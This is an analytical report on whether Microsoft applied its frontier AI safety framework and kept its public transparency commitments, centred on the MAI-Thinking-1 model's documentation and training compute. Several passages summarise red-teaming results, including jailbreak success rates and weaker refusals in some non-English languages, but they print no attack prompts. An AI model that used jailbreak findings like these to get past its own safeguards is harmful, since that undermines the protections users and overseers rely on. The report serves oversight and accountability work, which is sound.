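In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues scored companies on public evidence of what they had done instead of grading their policies. Under that method, a company that tests a model thoroughly and publishes nothing can get the same "no" as a company that never ran the test. Although harsh as a measure of safety, this is a sensible way to measure transparency. It is much closer to the strong reading of Commitment VII than either the SaferAI study or a letter grade for a new policy.

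The results still can't substitute for a grade on the Seoul commitments, because the White House promises do not require a company to set risk thresholds or publish a safety framework. Microsoft could do well on them by, for example, reporting a model's limitations and its effects on bias, while disclosing nothing about how the model rated on weapons or cyberattacks.

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index does not grade Microsoft. The Index would be a more natural source for such a judgement, because it assesses companies' conduct as well as their frameworks.

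## Has Microsoft reported how it applied the framework to its own models?

Microsoft's 2026 transparency report gives no screening result or risk classification for any model. Neither do the main public documents on MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft released in June 2026. The framework probably did not require a classification for this model, but readers have to infer that from its size and test scores because Microsoft does not state in those documents whether it screened the model.

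### The annual transparency reports

Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in 2024, before it had a framework to apply. The 2025 report came out only a few months after the framework. The 2026 report is the first to cover a full year with the framework in force, so it is the best place to look for details of how Microsoft applied it.

Most of the figures Microsoft gives in 2026 are counts of how often a process ran, and they show little about what it found.

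| Figure | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, July 2025 to June 2026 | Microsoft checks releases on a large scale | How many reviews concerned frontier models, and how many releases Microsoft stopped |
| More than 450 Sensitive Use reviews in the same period | Specialists examine high-impact uses | Ratings on the tracked capabilities |
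| More than 100 red-team operations in 2025 | Microsoft attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, 1.5 times as often as a year earlier | Most of the targets and results |
| Eight outside organisations with expertise in high-severity risks | People with relevant knowledge took part in testing | Which models they tested and what they found |

Sensitive Use reviews have a different purpose from frontier risk assessments. A review starts when a foreseeable use could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Software that decides who gets healthcare first would qualify. The framework covers what a model can do, whoever uses it, so a model could go through a Sensitive Use review without anyone measuring how much it would help someone make a biological weapon.

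The eight outside organisations come closest to the framework's concerns because their expertise covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They include government research institutes and firms. Ten more firms did general risk assessment and red teaming. This information is useful under Commitment VIII, which covers the role of outsiders. Under the strong reading of Commitment VII, the public would also need to learn something about the results.

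Microsoft's security response centre also received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated over 600 of them to full AI safety or security cases. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, a category of frontier risk, was among the three most frequent subjects. Microsoft does not report whether any of those submissions showed a model giving real help with a weapon, or which models they concerned.

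In its 2026 report, Microsoft assessed its image generator MAI-Image-2 as having a low "empirical risk profile" for harmful images. Staff reviewed more than 2,000 generated images and found very few that were potentially harmful, all of them ambiguous. This assessment is separate from the framework's four risk levels, one of which is also called "low", and the report contains no classification under those levels.

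The case study on the image models is a good example of implementation reporting, although it falls under a different policy. Microsoft says it tested the first model without safety filters and found that it could produce some harmful images. It then added filters, tested again, and made them stricter for pictures of children, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. Readers learn what the company tested, what went wrong and what it changed, without learning how to misuse the model. Microsoft could write a similar page about a leading indicator assessment, but where it mentions the Frontier Governance Framework in the report, it describes only the policy or its revision.

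### Sharing with governments and the Hiroshima report

Evidence about testing could also go to governments. In the 2026 report, Microsoft describes separate agreements it announced in May 2026 with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the agreements, evaluators with national security expertise "can help examine" how Microsoft's models behave, including when someone tries to misuse them or get around their safeguards.

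CAISI belongs to Microsoft's home government, so it is one of the "trusted actors" with whom companies should share what they cannot publish. The agreement shows that Microsoft has a way to share such information, but not what it has shared. Microsoft describes what evaluators can do but does not name a model that either institute has tested. The agreements came two years after Seoul, although Microsoft may have shared information informally before then.

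Microsoft also has research agreements with Australia and Singapore, but these are less related to what the framework covers. The Australian agreement is about people's overreliance on chatbots, and the Singaporean one covers the security of AI agents, safety in Southeast Asian languages and trusted access to frontier models.

In April 2025 Microsoft also submitted a voluntary report under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative whose reporting framework the OECD runs. Companies use that framework to describe how they manage AI risks across the organisation, so it is better suited to explaining a policy than to reporting a model's results. The report is also limited because Microsoft submitted it two months after publishing its own framework and four months before announcing its general model MAI-1-preview. IntuitionLabs' *Microsoft MAI Models Explained* (2026) dates that announcement to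 28 August 2025. In May 2026 the OECD released a second version of the reporting framework, with new questions on AI agents.

### What Microsoft published about MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 is a better test than any company-wide report because Microsoft built the model from scratch and published a lot about it. It is a general-purpose model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's own models, released it to selected customers on 2 June 2026.

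At launch, six fields in Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, including acceptable use policy, supported languages and public data summary, contained only the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information." For safety evaluations, Microsoft AI referred readers to a technical paper. Microsoft later supplied the missing data summary. Its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day the company put the model on the EU market.

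The model's page in Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue for developers, was more informative by mid-August. That page, Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), warns that the company has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted content without human oversight or other controls. It has no results for weapons, cyberattacks or advanced autonomy, and no risk classification. It refers to a "§2.5" that is not on the page, so a longer card may exist.

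The remaining document is Microsoft AI's technical paper, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which runs to more than 100 pages. Its evaluation and red-teaming chapters contain no risk classification. Microsoft AI writes that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities and uplift "are out of scope for this release", which partly explains why. This appears in a passage on testing by Microsoft's central AI Red Team and outside vendors, so it might mean only that those testers did not run such evaluations, but the more natural reading is that nobody ran them for this release.

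The paper does contain evidence that bears on the three original tracked capabilities, though none of it answers the framework's question.

Microsoft AI tested MAI-Thinking-1's refusals on weapons topics. It measured how often the model responded safely to highly sensitive requests and how often it helped with harmless ones, then compared the results with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics were among the areas where MAI-Thinking-1 did best by comparison. But refusal tests don't measure how much the model could help an attacker who got past its refusals, which a deeper capability assessment is supposed to do.

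Microsoft AI tested its model with about 9,500 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, across many kinds of harm. Simple jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time, combinations of techniques 17.6%, and attacks that adapt to the model's responses 26.8%. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were broadly similar, so the weakness isn't specific to Microsoft's model. Because some jailbreaks work, the refusal scores can't substitute for a test of the model's knowledge.

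Microsoft AI published results from two CyberSecEval tests, which check whether a model writes code with known security flaws, not whether it can carry out cyberattacks. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 63 on both, against 62 and 56 for Sonnet 4.6. These scores are useful to customers who want secure software, but a model that writes secure code may still be good at breaking into other people's systems. The paper also includes a refusal score for cyber harm, and the independent red teaming covered cyber misuse.

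The paper gives the most information on advanced autonomy. The model solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 difficult programming problems from real projects, and 46.0% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which involves completing work through a computer's command line. The framework's autonomy levels require results in hours or days of human work, but Microsoft AI does not convert the scores, so a reader cannot tell whether they would amount to "low", "medium" or "high".

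Microsoft AI also explains the safety bar that each version had to clear before release. It compared recent training recipes on safety, needless refusals and quality, worked out the best available trade-off, and set the bar at a fixed percentile along it. A new version also had to be no worse than the last accepted one. This is a sensible way to prevent backsliding, but the bar depends on what the company can currently achieve, so a model could offer the best available trade-off and still be too dangerous to release. Commitment II calls for thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable.

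### How much computing power did it take?

The lowest legal threshold that brings a model within the framework's current scope is the EU's 10^25 operations. Microsoft AI does not give the total number of operations for MAI-Thinking-1, but it gives enough detail to estimate it.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, but it uses only a small part of them for any one token, and only those active parameters count in this estimate. Microsoft AI gives their number as 34.7 billion, which it rounds to 35 billion elsewhere.

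- **Pre-training:** 6 × 34.7 billion × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 6.2 × 10^24 operations.
- **Mid-training** (a second stage on selected data): 6 × 34.7 billion × 3.55 trillion tokens ≈ 0.7 × 10^24.
- **Total before reinforcement learning:** about 7.0 × 10^24.

The hardware figures allow a rough check. Microsoft AI used 8,192 chips for pre-training, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, and achieved about 20% of that peak. It lost 51 hours to overhead, which it says was a tenth of the run, so the chips did roughly 459 hours of useful work. Multiplying these numbers gives 6.8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training. This is slightly above the first estimate, partly because the rule of thumb leaves out some of the computation for relating tokens to one another. Adding a proportional amount for mid-training brings the total to about 7.6 × 10^24.

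Microsoft AI used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, merged them, and ran a final round on the merged model. It doesn't disclose how many operations the reinforcement learning took. For the total to reach 10^25, reinforcement learning would have to add between 2.4 and 3.0 × 10^24 operations, or roughly a third to two-fifths of the operations used in all earlier training.

That is possible. In the largest job, 768 chips updated the model while 4,096 generated the answers it learned from. If the 768 ran at the same speed and efficiency as the chips in pre-training, they would need about 90 days to add 3.0 × 10^24 operations. The total would rise faster if regulators also counted the computation used to generate answers. So the model probably stayed below the EU threshold, but the margin is small enough that the undisclosed figure matters. Its total is far below the 10^26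 operations set in the California and New York laws.

### Did the framework apply to this model?

If the total was under 10^25, Microsoft's 2026 rules probably did not require it to screen MAI-Thinking-1, unless the European Commission designated the model or another frontier law covered it. In that case, Microsoft had no leading indicator result or risk classification to report. If reinforcement learning pushed the total above 10^25, the framework would require screening.

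Microsoft would have had a harder time leaving the model out under the 2025 version, which required screening whenever a team was optimising a model for frontier capabilities. The paper is largely an account of optimising a model for reasoning and software engineering. But the screening probably would not have led to a deeper capability assessment. SWE-Bench Pro is a suitable test for one of the framework's six general skills, because the best models in the paper's comparison score below 70% on it. Of the six models with a result, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the highest score, at 58.6%, and MAI-Thinking-1 had the lowest. MAI-Thinking-1 therefore did not show the significant jump beyond existing models that would have led to a deeper assessment.

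The Seoul commitments may not cover MAI-Thinking-1 either, since they apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Microsoft AI writes that the model "does not lead the field", and its other scores support this. It trailed GPT-5.4 by 29 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by almost nine on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. However, Microsoft advertises on the Foundry page that the model "matches frontier-model performance" on SWE-Bench Pro. That is fair as a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 53.4%, but it is an awkward claim if Microsoft treats the model as short of the frontier.

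The lack of a rating for MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft broke a promise. It better illustrates the gap that the promise leaves for models without a deeper assessment, because an outsider needed a 100-page paper, a rule of thumb and several assumptions to conclude that the model was probably out of scope.

Microsoft had other new models besides MAI-Thinking-1. According to IntuitionLabs, its in-house family spanned five categories by early September 2026 and included a coding model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Microsoft's August line-up also included a cybersecurity model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Because the framework tracks help with cyberattacks, that model's documentation is an obvious next place to look for a risk classification.

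### Microsoft's best defence

Microsoft can fairly claim that it released MAI-Thinking-1 with care. It began with a private preview for selected customers, then did what it calls "broader testing", and opened a public preview only in August. If the model had been more dangerous than expected, fewer people would have had access to it at first. Staged release is one of the safeguards in the framework. It reduces risk, but the public doesn't learn from it what the risk is, so it helps Microsoft more on Commitment III than on VII.

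The published evaluations are a stronger defence because they give evidence of what the company did with a particular model, which a policy alone does not. Microsoft AI reported unfavourable results, including jailbreak rates and the model's willingness to answer requests in Yoruba, Burmese and several other languages that it reliably refused in English. In fifteen rounds of internal red teaming, testers worked through more than 2,170 scenarios, and Microsoft AI lists what they did not cover, such as the model's use of tools. It also reports that attacks in the highest-priority categories succeeded about 22% less often after fixes. However, the evaluations mostly concern ordinary misuse and harmful content, while the Seoul commitments are about severe risks.

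Microsoft could also point to the exceptions in Commitment VII. These would justify withholding test questions about weapons, and perhaps the exact computing power used for reinforcement learning if that would reveal costs to competitors. But they do little to explain why Microsoft did not say whether MAI-Thinking-1 fell within the framework or had passed the first screening. Neither fact would help an attacker, and Microsoft had already published far more sensitive commercial details, including the model's architecture, the composition of its training data and the number of chips it used.
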